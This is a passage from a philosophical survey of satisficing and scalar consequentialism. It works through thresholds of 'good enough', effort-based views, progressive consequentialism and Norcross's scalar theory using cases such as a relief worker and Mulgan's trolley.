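The relief worker's worst outcome is worth 0 and the best is worth 100. A level of 50 sets the threshold for a good enough outcome at 50, a fraction of 0.4 sets it at 40, and a margin of 15 sets it at 85.

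| Act | Value | Level 50 | Fraction 0.4 | Margin 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seize the lorry | 100 | right | right | right |
| Drive all night | 90 | right | right | right |
| Ordinary delivery | 60 | right | right | wrong |
| Stay at home | 0 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The absolute-level version needs its clause about the best available outcome to handle emergencies. If the only options were worth −10, −40 and −100, none would reach 50, and without the clause the agent would act wrongly whatever she did.

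Measuring the fraction from the worst outcome also avoids a problem with negative numbers. If the best available outcome is worth −10, ninety percent of that is −9, which no available act can reach. But measuring this way means that adding a terrible option can make a lazy act right. Suppose the relief worker could also burn down the village's grain store, an outcome worth −200, though she has no wish to. The distance from worst to best is now 300, so the bar drops to −200 + 0.4 × 300 = −80. Staying at home, worth 0, is now right only because she could have burned down the store.

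Hurka's distinction between absolute and comparative satisficing separates the fixed level from the two formulas that depend on the other options. In *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2004), Hurka argues that the appeal of such a formal principle can depend on what one thinks is good. Nietzsche's wish for society to maximise the excellence of its few most excellent members is understandable if excellence is what matters, but nobody would want society to maximise the happiness of its happiest members. Hurka finds the absolute level very attractive if the good is something subjective, such as happiness. That fits the hotel example, where the family will be comfortable in either room. The absolute level is less helpful to someone who thinks knowledge or achievement is good in itself, and who might see no point at which there is enough of it.

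The top row of the table is the same under every formula, because the best outcome is always good enough. Someone might turn to satisficing because she is appalled that maximising would require the worker to rob a stranger. Satisficing removes the requirement, but the robbery is still right. Lowering the standard from best to good enough makes more acts right and never makes a right act wrong. Anyone who wants to forbid the robbery needs a constraint or a different ranking of outcomes.

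### Getting up from the couch

Bradley's central objection is that satisficing consequentialism permits what he calls the gratuitous prevention of goodness. Suppose that if a man stays on his couch, the outcome will be worth 100, and if he gets up and interferes, it will be worth only 20. He has no reason to interfere, but if an outcome worth 20 is good enough, the view permits him to.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. If it is 50, we can make the interference leave 50, and a margin of 15 below the best lets him reduce 100 to 85 for no reason. We can build such a case for any rule that permits less than the best and depends only on the values of the available outcomes. For example, an absolute threshold of 50 permits the worker to make the delivery when her options are worth 100, 90, 60 and 0. Now suppose that a well-stocked convoy is already on its way, so the village will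 get an outcome worth 100 if she stays at home. She can stop some of the lorries and reduce this to 60, and her other two options are worth 90 and 0. These are the same four values, so the rule must also permit her to stop the lorries.

Most people think that failing to provide the best outcome is different from taking it away, and a deontologist can appeal to this difference. But consequentialists usually deny that it matters in itself whether someone brought about a result by acting or by failing to act, and Jamieson and Elliot describe this denial as central to what separates consequentialists from deontologists. A satisficer could count harmful interference as an extra evil when ranking outcomes, but the 60 for stopping the convoy is a net value, which already includes whatever the theorist wants to subtract for interference. We can always describe a bigger convoy or a smaller disruption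 to get back to 60.

Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, notices a related oddity. A satisficer might naturally say that someone who brings about more than enough good has gone beyond the call of duty. If 20 is enough, the man who stays on his couch exceeds it by 80, so staying there would count as supererogatory.

Choosing a better threshold therefore can't rescue satisficing. *When Enough Is Not Enough* (Weber 2025) traces the problem to a mismatch between how good an outcome is and how hard it is to bring about. A low threshold allows people to neglect easy acts that would have wonderful results, while a high one requires them to make great sacrifices for outcomes that are barely better. If the theory was meant to excuse people from excessive sacrifices, it should have been about how much they must sacrifice.

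### Falling short only to avoid a sacrifice

Tim Mulgan had already used a more violent example in a 2001 paper, *How Satisficers Get Away with Murder*. Turri describes it in *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily*. A trolley carrying ten people is rolling towards a cliff. Mary is on a bridge over the track with a heavy sandbag, a light sandbag and a bystander called Bob. She can do any of the following without sacrificing anything herself.

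- Throw the heavy bag, which stops the trolley and saves everyone.
- Throw the light bag, which leaves the trolley teetering on the edge, so that two passengers fall out and die.
- Throw Bob, who dies, as does one passenger.
- Shoot Bob, whose body then stops the trolley and saves all ten passengers.

Mulgan starts from the satisficer's claim that throwing the light bag is good enough. If it is, then so is any act with an outcome at least as good. Counting Bob, nine of the eleven people survive if Mary throws the light bag, and ten survive if she shoots him. So shooting Bob is also good enough, and satisficing permits Mary to murder him even though she could throw a heavy sandbag instead.

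Turri denies the starting claim. On his condition, an outcome isn't good enough if the agent could have achieved a better one without giving up anything that matters appreciably to her. Mary gives up nothing by throwing the heavy bag, so no worse outcome is good enough. The condition also resolves the couch case, since the man gives up nothing by staying there. Turri thinks it isn't too demanding to require people to do better when that involves no personal sacrifice, which seems right. But his condition conflicts with the lesson Slote drew from the hotel case, because the manager who can see both keys must now give the guest the better room.

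Turri considers a version in which Mary has a weak spine and throwing the heavy bag would paralyse her. He replies that his condition is only necessary, so it doesn't entail that throwing the light bag is permissible, and that it is no longer clear whether Mary must throw the heavy one. A worse problem is that, counting lives, the best outcome Mary can now bring about without a sacrifice is the one in which she shoots Bob. Throwing the light bag leaves nine survivors rather than ten, so Turri's condition rules it out and leaves her a choice between murder and paralysis. Similarly, if the relief worker can rob a stranger without sacrificing anything she cares about, the bar for her is 100, and the condition forbids her to make the delivery or even to drive all night. To avoid these results, Turri would have to count becoming a robber or a murderer as a serious personal sacrifice, which it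 may well be for most people, but not for everyone.

Turri admits that he has no sufficient condition for being good enough. Rogers (2010), in *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism*, tries to say more. Bradley had discussed a formula, which he credited to a conversation with Garrett Cullity, that allows an agent to do less than the best only if the outcome reaches a fixed level and every better act would make her worse off. Bradley agreed that this doesn't permit anyone to prevent good for no reason, but rejected it because the reason could be weak. With the level at 50, someone could bring about an outcome worth 50 instead of one worth 10,000 to keep his feet dry. Rogers calls this an inappropriate rather than a gratuitous prevention of goodness, and rules it out by requiring the agent's sacrifice to be significant compared with what is at stake.

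Rogers also asks whether the better outcome would be appreciably better, given the trouble of bringing it about. In one example, Trent is relaxing on a bench and would get a little more pleasure if he walked to a snack stand and bought a chocolate bar. Rogers thinks he may stay on the bench, because the gain isn't appreciable given the effort. This seems sensible, and Rogers's theory also forbids Mary to shoot Bob when throwing the heavy bag would require little sacrifice from her. But Rogers offers no precise method for deciding which sacrifices are comparatively significant, so in hard cases the theory only lists the considerations that matter, and readers have to weigh them for themselves.

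Mulgan objected that views like Turri's aren't really consequentialist, because they define obligations partly by costs to the agent and not just by features of outcomes. Rogers replies that an agent's having borne a cost is itself a feature of the outcome. Both have a point. The values 100, 90, 60 and 0 aren't enough to work out what Turri's worker may do, because we also need to know how much of the harm in each outcome falls on her. On Turri's view, then, rightness doesn't depend only on how good the consequences are, the thesis Slote separated from maximising and wanted to keep. It does still depend only on the consequences, but in a looser sense that would also cover a rule about goats in Texas.

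### A ceiling on effort

Chappell's 2019 paper replaces sacrifice with willpower. He compares two people who could save many lives by giving away the same part of their savings. One has never considered doing so. The other set up the transfer while sleepwalking and dreamt about it, so by morning the idea seems fairly normal, and she only has to refrain from cancelling it. They stand to lose the same amount, but Chappell thinks that morality asks more of the person who has to bring herself to donate. Similarly, a lazy man may know that he would enjoy going to the gym and still find it hard to make himself go, so the difficulty can't just be a loss of welfare. The relevant effort is getting oneself to do something, not lifting the weights.

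Chappell then sets a ceiling, X, on the willpower that morality can demand. An act is permissible if and only if it produces at least as much good as every alternative the agent could perform using up to X willpower, or up to the willpower the act itself takes, whichever is greater. So someone who uses X or less must do the best she can with up to X, while someone who uses more must do the best she can with no more willpower than she is using.

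Suppose that staying at home takes the relief worker no willpower, the delivery takes 2 units, the night drive 8 and the robbery 12, because violence repels her. If the ceiling is 5, the delivery is the best she can do below it, so the delivery is permissible and staying at home is wrong. The night drive is also permissible, because nothing that takes 8 units or fewer has a better outcome, and it is supererogatory. If the ceiling were 10, the delivery would be wrong. The rule also forbids getting up from the couch to interfere, because staying there is easier and better.

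By the same reasoning, the robbery is supererogatory too. Chappell accepts a similar verdict about pushing someone in front of a trolley to save five lives. He says this may be beyond the call of duty for a typical agent because it is so hard to do. For a worker who found violence easy, taking the lorry would be the only permissible act. A consequentialist who trusts the ranking may not mind this, but it is strange to treat a strong revulsion against robbing people as a human weakness that morality should make allowances for.

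Without some way to fix X, the ceiling would be as arbitrary as Slote's bar. Chappell fixes it with a theory on which people deserve blame when they act with inadequate concern for others. X is the amount of willpower that a given person must be willing to exert for the general good at a given time to count as adequately concerned. A selfish man needs a great deal of willpower to treat others decently, so his ceiling is high, and he can't excuse himself by pointing out how hard he finds it to care. A malicious man who would find it a strain not to spoil things for others can't use this excuse either, because his ceiling rises to cover the effort of restraining himself. If the selfish man becomes kinder and needs only a quarter as much willpower, his ceiling drops to a quarter of what it was.

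This makes blame prior to permissibility, whereas many people would say that we blame someone because she did something impermissible. Chappell defends this order partly by arguing that blaming someone even slightly differs sharply from not blaming them at all, so this difference can be the basis for the line between right and wrong. But the theory of blame must still supply the line between adequate and inadequate concern, and Chappell assumes that it can.

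Chappell thinks a different objection is the most serious. A woman who trains for a marathon uses willpower that she could have used to help others, which would probably have done more good. On the formula as it stands, her training is wrong. Chappell tentatively replies that never spending effort on one's own projects, as a lifelong policy, would be much harder than giving up any one of them. If somebody really could live like that without strain, he accepts that she ought to. He is similarly firm about Adam, who has taken a pill that temporarily suppresses his attachments. Adam could calmly let his best friend die to save five strangers, although he knows he'll be devastated when the drug wears off. Chappell holds that Adam must save the five if that is best.

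Chappell also agrees with maximising consequentialists about what people have most reason to do. His own theory covers only permissibility, in the sense tied to blame. The relief worker who makes the ordinary delivery may not be blameworthy, but on his view she still had more reason to do something better. Slote had hoped to show that the delivery could be perfectly all right, whereas Chappell comes closer to excusing her for it.

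### Saving one child when you could save two

In *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (*Ergo*, 2023), Slater argues that Mulgan's objection still applies to any theory based on effort. Slater starts from a case by Joe Horton in which a building is about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, save one child by letting the building crush your arms, or save both in the same way. You may do nothing, because losing your arms is such a terrible sacrifice. But if you are going to lose them anyway, you must surely save both children.

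Chappell's formula gets this right, since it forbids anyone who exerts effort above the ceiling to use that effort less productively than she could. Slater then changes the case so that the second child has a cold, which you would catch. Knowing this makes it very slightly harder to bring yourself to save both. Saving one child is now the best you can do with the willpower it takes, so the formula permits you to leave the other to die.

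The general case has three options. The first is doing nothing, which takes no effort and is permissible. The second takes 5 units of effort and produces 10 units of good. The third takes slightly more effort and produces 10,000 units of good. A theory that sets the ceiling on required effort at zero permits all three. In Slater's murder case, the second option is shooting Bob and the third is pushing a sandbag, and the agent must make a terrible sacrifice to do either. A maximiser who condones a murder can at least say that the result was the best possible, but the effort-based satisficer condones one while admitting that a better option was available for almost no extra effort.

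Raising the ceiling would rule out the murder, but then doing nothing would also be wrong, and you would have to give up your arms. Chappell himself says that it should never be permissible to do a little good when you could do a huge amount with slightly more effort, so his theory seems to fail his own test.

Slater tries several repairs on Chappell's behalf. One is to require the best result at *roughly* the same level of effort. Suppose £50 saves one child and £100 saves two, and a donor finds it about equally hard to give anything from £50 to £99 but winces at £100. If she was going to give £50, she must look for the best result within that range, so she gives £99, which saves one child and buys some toys. She never considers the extra pound that would save another child. If she has to look again from £99, she moves up to £100 and must then look again from there, so small steps could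 take her to an enormous sacrifice.

Another fix forbids an act if an alternative requiring similar effort would do *significantly* more good. If we measure significance as a proportion, Bob's death stops being significant when there are 1,000 people on the trolley. If one life is always significant, the rule permits a person to do the bare minimum but keeps forbidding anyone who gives more than she must from stopping, because a few more pounds would save another life.

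Weber thinks the ceiling itself is the mistake. He describes a man with a spare bouquet who could take it to an elderly neighbour in bad weather, giving her mild enjoyment at a slight burden to himself. Nobody would blame him for staying home, but the burden is well below any plausible ceiling, so Chappell's theory requires him to go. Weber also imagines a person stuck on a railway track who can save himself only by blowing up a train full of passengers. Refraining means dying, which is a burden above any ceiling, yet he surely must refrain.

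Weber proposes looking at how much extra good an agent gets for each extra unit of burden. For a better and more burdensome act *a* and its alternative *b*, the ratio is

(goodness of *a* − goodness of *b*) ÷ (burden of *a* − burden of *b*).

On Weber's view, an act is permissible if and only if it meets two conditions. No equally or less burdensome alternative has a better outcome, and no more burdensome alternative has a ratio of extra good to extra burden that reaches a certain threshold. Weber leaves open whether burdens are losses of welfare or demands on the will, and doesn't say what the threshold should be.

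If we measure burdens by the relief worker's figures for willpower, moving from staying at home to the delivery gains 60 for 2 units, a ratio of 30. Moving from the delivery to the night drive gains 30 for 6 units, a ratio of 5, and moving from the delivery to the robbery gains 40 for 10 units, a ratio of 4. If the threshold is 6, she may make the delivery but must not stay at home. If it is 4.5, the delivery is wrong because the night drive's ratio of 5 is above the threshold.

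The ratio also handles Slater's recipe. Suppose that the last option takes 5.1 units of effort. Moving to it from the middle option gains 9,990 for 0.1 units of effort, a ratio of 99,900. Moving to it from doing nothing has a ratio of about 1,960. Any threshold between these two figures permits doing nothing and forbids the murder. This is an advance on a ceiling, which couldn't give that verdict.

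Slater had also considered a ratio, though still combined with a ceiling, and found a case that seems to count against Weber's version too. In this case, Mary can reach either the gun or the sandbag only by a path on which she will lose her legs, and she hates Bob so much that turning away from the gun would take vastly more willpower. The extra good of sparing Bob is then small relative to the extra effort, so she is permitted to shoot him, simply because she hates him. Measuring effort by what a typical person would find difficult avoids this result. But then, as Slater says, the theory no longer reflects the strain that this particular agent feels, which was a large part of the reason for caring about effort. Weber could measure burdens by welfare instead, so that hatred would matter less, though frustrating a lifelong wish presumably reduces welfare too. One could also reply that such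 a person is very unusual and our intuitions about her aren't reliable. But maximisers often say similar things about their own awkward cases, and those cases were part of what made satisficing attractive.

### Improving the world

Jamieson and Elliot want to avoid arbitrary thresholds. If the satisficer requires us to achieve 20 percent of what is best, they ask, why not 19.9 or 20.1? Their progressive consequentialism is roughly the view that a right act is one whose consequences improve the world. Improvement, like maximisation, is a natural threshold. They find the idea in Mill, who wrote that in an improving society the domain of duty is "always widening", as what was once uncommon virtue becomes an obligation.

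By itself, the requirement to improve the world has the same fault they found in satisficing, since N and N+1 may both be improvements. They therefore add an efficiency requirement that no alternative taking the same effort would increase value more. We should take this to cover alternatives that take less effort too, as they seem to intend, so that it forbids the man on the couch to get up and interfere.

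It is harder to say what the act must improve on. Jamieson and Elliot consider several baselines.

Comparing the world after the act with the world before it makes the agent's obligations depend on events outside her control. If things are about to get much better anyway, she doesn't have to do anything, and is even allowed to do some damage. If a catastrophe is coming, she may have to make an enormous effort to prevent a net loss.

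They could instead compare the result with what would happen if she did nothing. But this gives weight to the distinction between acting and not acting, which consequentialists distrust. It also fails when the world would improve if she did nothing and every intervention would make it worse. Doing nothing can't be an improvement on itself, so she would have to choose the least harmful intervention.

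Another baseline is what the agent would do if she followed her natural inclinations. That makes morality extremely demanding for Gandhi, who has to improve on his own good works, and very easy for the fraudster Bernard Madoff, who only has to show a little common decency. Using a typical person's behaviour as the baseline would avoid this, but someone would have to decide what to expect of a typical person, and that decision would again be arbitrary.

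Jamieson and Elliot take as their baseline the world as it would be if the agent didn't exist at the time, but with the effects of her past actions still in place. On this baseline, the man on the couch should stay where he is, because things would go just as well without him and he can't improve on that. The baseline also gives a plausible result for the relief worker if nobody else would help the village. Her delivery improves on 0, so she may leave the lorry alone, provided that the robbery takes more effort. But if she didn't exist, the agency might have sent another driver, who would have made the same delivery. The baseline is then 60, and her delivery improves nothing, so she must drive all night or take the lorry. It seems unfair that she must do more because she has a reliable colleague.

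Jamieson and Elliot discuss an awkward case for their theory. Suppose the world would be worth N without a certain woman and N+2 if she followed her kind inclinations, but she suppresses them and produces N+1, which still improves on the baseline. They reply that suppressing her kindness probably takes at least as much effort as following it, in which case the efficiency requirement forbids it. Alternatively, they say, a defender of the theory can accept that she has done all that morality demands and that doing better would have been supererogatory. The first reply is better, because the second would let her prevent good for no reason, and Bradley's objection would apply again.

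Neither reply helps with Slater's version of the collapsing building. Both children would die if you didn't exist, so letting them die improves nothing and is wrong. If those three options are the only ones, you must give up your arms. But saving one child is an improvement, and saving the other as well takes slightly more effort, so the efficiency requirement doesn't apply. Progressive consequentialism therefore requires you to give up both arms to save one child, but permits you to leave the second behind because he has a cold.

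## The view that acts are better or worse but none is required

Satisficers face problems near the line between right and wrong acts, whether they draw it at a level of value, at a share of the best or at a ceiling on effort. A consequentialist could respond by not drawing a line at all. Slote considered this option in a 1985 book and called it "scalar morality", because acts are judged on a scale. Alastair Norcross has been its main defender since then. In *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism* (2006), he proposed that utilitarians should say how good states of affairs are and how acts compare with one another, and make no further claims about duty. He defended the same idea at book length in *Morality by degrees* (2020).

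The view's central principle, which Norcross calls Core Consequentialism, is that how much morally better or worse an act is than its alternatives, and how much more or less reason there is to do it, depends entirely on how much better or worse the world containing it is. The gaps between the relief worker's four outcomes are 10, 30 and 60, so she has only slightly more reason to seize the lorry than to drive all night. According to Norcross, someone who knows the ranking and the gaps knows all the fundamental moral facts about the relief worker's options, and there is no further fact about which one morality demands.

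Scalar consequentialists do without the category of permission, so their view isn't a very permissive one. They don't say that the worker may stay at home, only that it is much worse than anything else she could do. Norcross discusses a doctor who could risk his life to fight an epidemic in a remote village. Going would be best. Norcross denies that the doctor has to go, but he also declines to say that a doctor who stays behind is morally unstained.

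Maximisers and satisficers can accept much of the scalar view. McElwee (2022), in *Right and Wrong*, points out that they too can rank every available act and measure the gaps, and that satisficers have to do so before they can set a threshold. The scalar view differs in claiming that we should drop obligation, permission and wrongness from fundamental moral theory. To support that claim, Norcross has to show not only that degrees matter but also that, once we have them, a line between permissible and wrong acts adds nothing.

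### Where the line falls

Norcross contrasts utilitarians with deontologists, who care whether an act is a lie or breaks a promise, which is usually a yes-or-no matter. Utilitarians care how much good an act does, which comes in degrees, so he asks why they should treat rightness as all or nothing. Lawlor (2009), in *The rejection of scalar consequentialism*, replies that there is nothing wrong with deriving an all-or-nothing property from one that comes in degrees. In the long jump, distance comes in degrees, but a competitor either wins or doesn't, and jumping an extra metre wouldn't make her more of a winner. This seems to answer the argument as stated, since we can always draw a line on a scale. But it would still be odd to care about the line if we cared only about what the scale measures, and Norcross's better arguments develop this thought.

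For the relief worker, the maximiser draws the line between right and wrong in the smallest of the three gaps, between 100 and 90. The night drive is then wrong, like staying at home, although it is 90 better than staying at home and only 10 worse than the robbery. Kagan (2025), in *Is Norcross Right about Right?*, points out that a maximiser can add that some wrong acts are much worse than others. But she then describes the four options exactly as Norcross does, except that she calls three of them wrong, and Norcross asks what that word adds.

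Suppose two relief workers, Ruth and Miriam, face the same four options in different districts. Ruth is wavering between the night drive and the lorry, and Miriam between staying at home and the delivery. You have time to phone one of them and talk her into the better act. Phoning Ruth would add 10 and, by the maximiser's standard, turn a wrong act into a right one. Phoning Miriam would add 60, though her act would still be wrong by that standard. Any consequentialist, including the maximiser, will want you to phone Miriam.

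Norcross's own example better isolates the importance of crossing the threshold. Suppose that acting rightly requires giving at least $10,000 to charity. Smith is choosing between giving $9,000 and $10,000, and Jones between $7,999 and $9,000. We can persuade only one of them to give the larger amount. If crossing the threshold mattered in itself, it should outweigh a difference of one dollar, and we should persuade Smith. But no utilitarian would think so, because persuading Jones raises $1,001 and persuading Smith raises only $1,000. Kagan finds one version of the case confusing, because a maximiser wouldn't set the threshold at a point where giving more would still do more good. He changes the case so that Smith and Jones have different best contributions, and then accepts that a consequentialist bystander has no reason to concentrate on Smith just because Smith would be doing the right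 thing.

McElwee reports Gerald Lang's objection that Norcross's reasoning would also show that facts about which acts are better don't matter, and Norcross wants to keep those facts. Suppose you could persuade either Smith to give 10 percent instead of 9 or Jones to give 11 percent instead of 10, with the same benefit to the poor. You would have no reason to prefer either, even though Jones's giving 11 percent would be better than anything Smith might do. But Norcross's principle compares the acts open to one person. You care how much better it would be for Jones to give 11 percent than 10, but not how his gift compares with Smith's. So Norcross can probably accept Lang's example and still hold that it matters which of a person's possible acts are better.

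A more serious objection is that the bystander is the wrong person to ask. Lawlor says the argument shows only that consequentialists don't care about permissibility, and Kagan thinks that whether Smith acts rightly should matter to Smith. In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, Norcross (2025) answers Kagan with an example about one's own acts. You are a utilitarian who wakes up with a hangover after making two decisions yesterday. In one, B was the best option and 10 units of happiness better than A. In the other, D was 11 units better than C, but E, which you had already ruled out, was better still. You know that a friend persuaded you to choose B over A or D over C, but not both, and you can't remember which. You should hope that you did D, even though you would then have acted wrongly both times.

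This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that acting rightly in itself makes things go better, but maximisers needn't think so. Kagan holds that to call an act "required" is to say that the reasons for it are decisive and settle how someone who conforms perfectly to morality would act. Norcross replies that if perfect conformity means acting on the strongest moral reasons, his arguments against maximising still apply, and if it means something else, Kagan hasn't explained what. The disagreement then looks fairly small, because Norcross already accepts that one act is best, and a maximiser who means no more than that by "required" disagrees with him only about the word.

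Norcross also argues that any cut-off would be arbitrary, including the maximiser's. People treat winning a race as special even when the runner-up is a fraction of a second behind, but they also give medals to the top three, and they could just as easily honour all three equally. Even a natural line needn't matter much. Norcross thinks a world is good if its inhabitants' experiences add up to more than zero and bad if they add up to less. He imagines two gods, Bart, who will create a world worth either −1 or +1, and Lisa, who will create one worth either +1 or a billion. If you can reason with only one of them, you should obviously talk to Lisa, even though only Bart is choosing between a good world and a bad one.

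Chappell's *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good* makes the related point that the maximiser's rule has an opposite, on which only the worst available act is wrong. Under this rule, the relief worker would act wrongly only by staying at home. Nobody holds it, and it sounds sillier than maximising, but it picks out a point on the scale just as definitely.

McElwee rejects the charge that satisficers draw an arbitrary line between permissible and impermissible acts. A moderately well-off person who gives away half her income clearly acts permissibly, and one who gives a pittance clearly doesn't. The boundary between them may be vague, but so is the boundary between being bald and not being bald. He is right that a vague line needn't be arbitrary. But Norcross can agree that the two people differ enormously and say that they differ only in how much good they do. McElwee needs another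 kind of difference between them, and he thinks he can find it in what we feel about each.

### Guidance without orders

Lawlor also has a practical objection. He grants that a scalar theory can guide action to some extent, but rejects Norcross's claim that we could abolish "ought" without seriously weakening morality as a guide. Norcross had argued that if one act is better than another, that is already a reason to prefer it, and that other reasons also guide us by degrees. For example, his choice between cauliflower and pizza depends on how much better for him he thinks the cauliflower is. If moral facts motivate only people who already care about morality, then learning that an act is far worse than the alternatives will motivate someone who cares about doing good, just as learning that it is wrong will motivate someone who cares about doing right.

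McElwee rejects the scalar view but defended it on this point in *Utilitas* in 2010, a year after Lawlor's paper appeared there. In his later paper, he compares a scalar theory to a consumer magazine. A magazine that named only the best car would be little use to readers who couldn't afford it, so a good one also lists the next best. Similarly, if the relief worker can't bring herself to rob anyone, it helps her to know that the night drive is nearly as good, and that if she won't do that either, the delivery is still much better than nothing.

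In *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way*, Sinhababu (2018) goes further and argues that graded advice is often better than a yes or no. Suppose, for example, that Aaron asks Mohua how to get to the airport. She says that the subway is best, a cab is fine, walking is bad and stealing a car is terrible. If she had to approve one option and reject the others, she would have to treat taking a cab like stealing a car.

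A scalar theory doesn't help someone whose only moral concern is to do the least that morality requires. Slote suggested that this might be a problem with the person and not with the theory. But a conscientious person can also want to know where the requirements stop. Suppose the relief worker has made the delivery, is exhausted, and asks whether she may now go home. Telling her that it would be better not to doesn't answer her question, and Norcross has to say that, at the fundamental level, the question has no answer.

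Norcross does allow people to go on talking as if there were a sharp line between right and wrong. Many people find instructions easier to follow than a balance of reasons, and a society that believes in such a line may be happier than one that doesn't. Consequentialists could compare the results of drawing the line in different places, and might find that different lines suit different societies. The line is then a tool, like a speed limit, and an agency could have good reason to teach its drivers that they must at least make the ordinary delivery. Norcross doesn't claim to know whether we would do better to keep or abandon such talk, and thinks that only extensive empirical research could settle the question.

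### Wrongness, guilt and blame

McElwee's main objection is that the scalar view leaves out the force of obligation. To call an act obligatory is to do more than strongly recommend it, and McElwee thinks the extra element comes from the emotions. People who judge that they have violated an obligation tend to feel guilty and to think they should, and others tend to blame them and to think they deserve it. Someone who considers cheating a friend feels a barrier to doing it, beyond the thought that another act would be better. A moral theory should include an account of when such feelings make sense, and a ranking of acts by their results doesn't.

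In 2006, Norcross considered whether a utilitarian could define wrongness in terms of blame and punishment. If "wrong" means that we ought to punish the agent, the definition is circular, because it explains one moral requirement by another. If it means that punishing the agent would have the best results, we get absurd verdicts. Norcross imagines Agnes, who has always done as much good as she could. Making a scapegoat of her would do a little more good than leaving her alone, so on this definition she has done something wrong. Norcross concluded that a utilitarian can't make blameworthiness part of the concept of wrongness.

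McElwee and Chappell both reply that Norcross examined acts such as shouting at people and punishing them, when he should have examined whether people deserve blame. Consequentialists can assess those acts by their results, but whether a person deserves blame is a question about a feeling, and the answer doesn't depend on what we would gain by expressing it. Similarly, it could be useful to show fear when there is nothing to be afraid of, or to believe something that all the evidence is against. Agnes is as undeserving of blame as anyone, even if punishing her would be useful.

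McElwee adds that Norcross relies on judgments of this kind himself, since he writes that we should care how good or bad the world is. If we assess feelings only by their effects, as Norcross's broader statements imply, then if caring had bad results, we shouldn't care. But it's hard to believe both that what matters is how the world goes and that its going badly doesn't merit anyone's concern.

Norcross returned to the subject in 2025, when *Utilitas* published *A symposium on Alastair Norcross's Morality By Degrees*. He now grants that failing to consider others impartially is a moral defect, but says that it bears only indirectly on the moral status of acts. He distrusts our sense of which feelings fit which acts, because religions, rulers and corporations influence it so much. A consequentialist could instead pick out the traits that conflict most with her theory, such as indifference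 to suffering, call the acts that typically flow from them "wrong", and defend this practice by its benefits.

The distrust is reasonable, since people have felt sincere outrage at many harmless things. Still, some cases seem much clearer than any theory about them. McElwee mentions people-traffickers, and it's hard to accept that outrage at them is appropriate only because it does some good. If it's also appropriate for another reason, a ranking of acts leaves out a fact about blame, though that fact alone doesn't tell us where the line between right and wrong falls.

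Mason (2025), in *Degrees and Demands*, accepts that morality has no sharp cut-off, but separates this from the idea that morality makes no demands. Norcross tends to conflate the two. Demands could come in degrees too, as when a parent means it when she says that her children must do their homework, but means it much more when she forbids them to accept friend requests from strangers.

In Mason's main example, a doctor tells an adult patient that an operation would very probably save his life, and leaves the choice to him. If the patient is an unconscious child and the parents object, the doctor will operate anyway, because saving the child is the right thing to do. In Mason's view, the reasons in the child's case command the operation rather than merely favour it, and a person deserves blame only for ignoring reasons that command.

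Norcross answers that the reasons to save the child are immensely stronger than the reasons to let the parents refuse, and that a very strong reason can feel like a command. But the adult might have as much to gain from his operation as the child, so the size of the benefit can't be the whole explanation. Norcross has to add that it's far better for a society to let adults refuse treatment than to let parents refuse it for their children. That explains why we should want people to treat the two cases differently. Mason thinks it also matters whether the doctor really must operate, but on Norcross's view there is no further fact about that.

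### "Right" as a word like "tall"

Few people would accept a theory on which nobody can truly say that murder is wrong. One way for scalar consequentialists to avoid this is to treat rightness as a matter of degree, as Sinhababu does. He suggests that English would be better off with the word "righter". In his example, Betsy breaks a promise to see a film with Daniel and stays at home playing video games. She could have burgled his house while he was out, or blown up the cinema. Keeping the promise is better than breaking it, but the difference is tiny compared with the difference between playing video games and committing mass murder. Sinhababu thinks we can see that rightness comes in degrees by considering everything an ordinary person could do.

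Sinhababu also wants to keep the word "right", and explains it by comparison with "tall". A seven-storey building is tall in a small town but not in midtown Manhattan, and its being tall isn't a further fact beyond its height. Toby gives 40 percent of his income to charity, which is clearly right compared with what most people give. But suppose he is choosing between 40 and 50 percent, and the extra money would come out of comforts with no significant moral value. Sinhababu is somewhat tempted to say that giving 50 percent is now the one right choice. Toby's options haven't changed, but we are now comparing his gift with a different one. Sinhababu leaves open which linguistic theory best explains this kind of shift.

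Norcross favours contextualism, the theory that what a speaker says by calling an act "right" depends on the conversation. On his account, an act is right if and only if it is at least as good as the appropriate alternative, and the conversation determines which alternative is appropriate. Among tired drivers, the appropriate alternative may be the ordinary delivery, so it is true when one of them says that the relief worker did the right thing by making it. Among strict utilitarians, it may be the robbery, and the same sentence is then false.

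Norcross imagines admirers of the novelist Ayn Rand discussing her work beside a shallow pond while children drown in it. When one of them says that it's perfectly permissible to carry on, he may be saying something true, because their conversation sets such a low standard for what is permissible. Norcross insists that he isn't endorsing what they do. On his view, whatever standard a conversation sets, saving the children would have been much better, and it would also have been better if the admirers had been inclined to call their inaction wrong.

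McElwee objects that we shouldn't adopt a standard just because the people in a conversation accept it. If some zealots think that morality requires everyone to risk death for strangers, we should ask whether they are right. He also thinks that Sinhababu misdescribes Toby. By common sense, giving 40 percent is permissible and admirable, and noticing that Toby could give 50 doesn't change that. Sinhababu may be tempted to think otherwise because "the right thing to do" suggests that only one act is right, which "permissible" doesn't. McElwee also worries that on such a view people could make their obligations easier by not mentioning better options.

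Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, presses Norcross to say which alternative is the appropriate one to compare an act with, and why. Norcross discusses a rescuer who saves seven people from a burning building and could have saved ten, at growing risk to himself. Two observers agree about how all his options compare, but one calls the act good and the other bad. Norcross suggests that they may mean different things by these words. Similarly, the basketball player Steve Nash, at six feet three, is tall for a Canadian man but not for a professional player, and people who accept both points have no remaining disagreement about his height.

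But the observers still disagree about what we can reasonably expect of a person in a fire, as Norcross half concedes when he says that this case seems different. He compares them to people who disagree about how much taller than the shortest professionals a player must be to count as tall. We could settle that by stipulation and nobody would mind. The observers would mind if we settled their disagreement that way, because what we can reasonably expect of people is the question satisficers have been trying to answer.

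The contextual account also makes Norcross's position harder to state. Kagan argues that if scalar consequentialists reject every account of rightness, Norcross can't also hold his own. If they claim only that rightness isn't fundamental, a maximiser can agree, and add the maximising account of rightness at a less fundamental level. Norcross replies that maximisers and satisficers disagree about a single property, whereas he denies that any such property exists. He holds that different speakers use "right" to pick out different properties, much as they use "here" to pick out different places, and his theory is about the word. His reply answers Kagan's charge of inconsistency. It also makes clear that the view is as radical as it first appeared, because the contextual account only explains how people can say true things with "right".

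### One question or three

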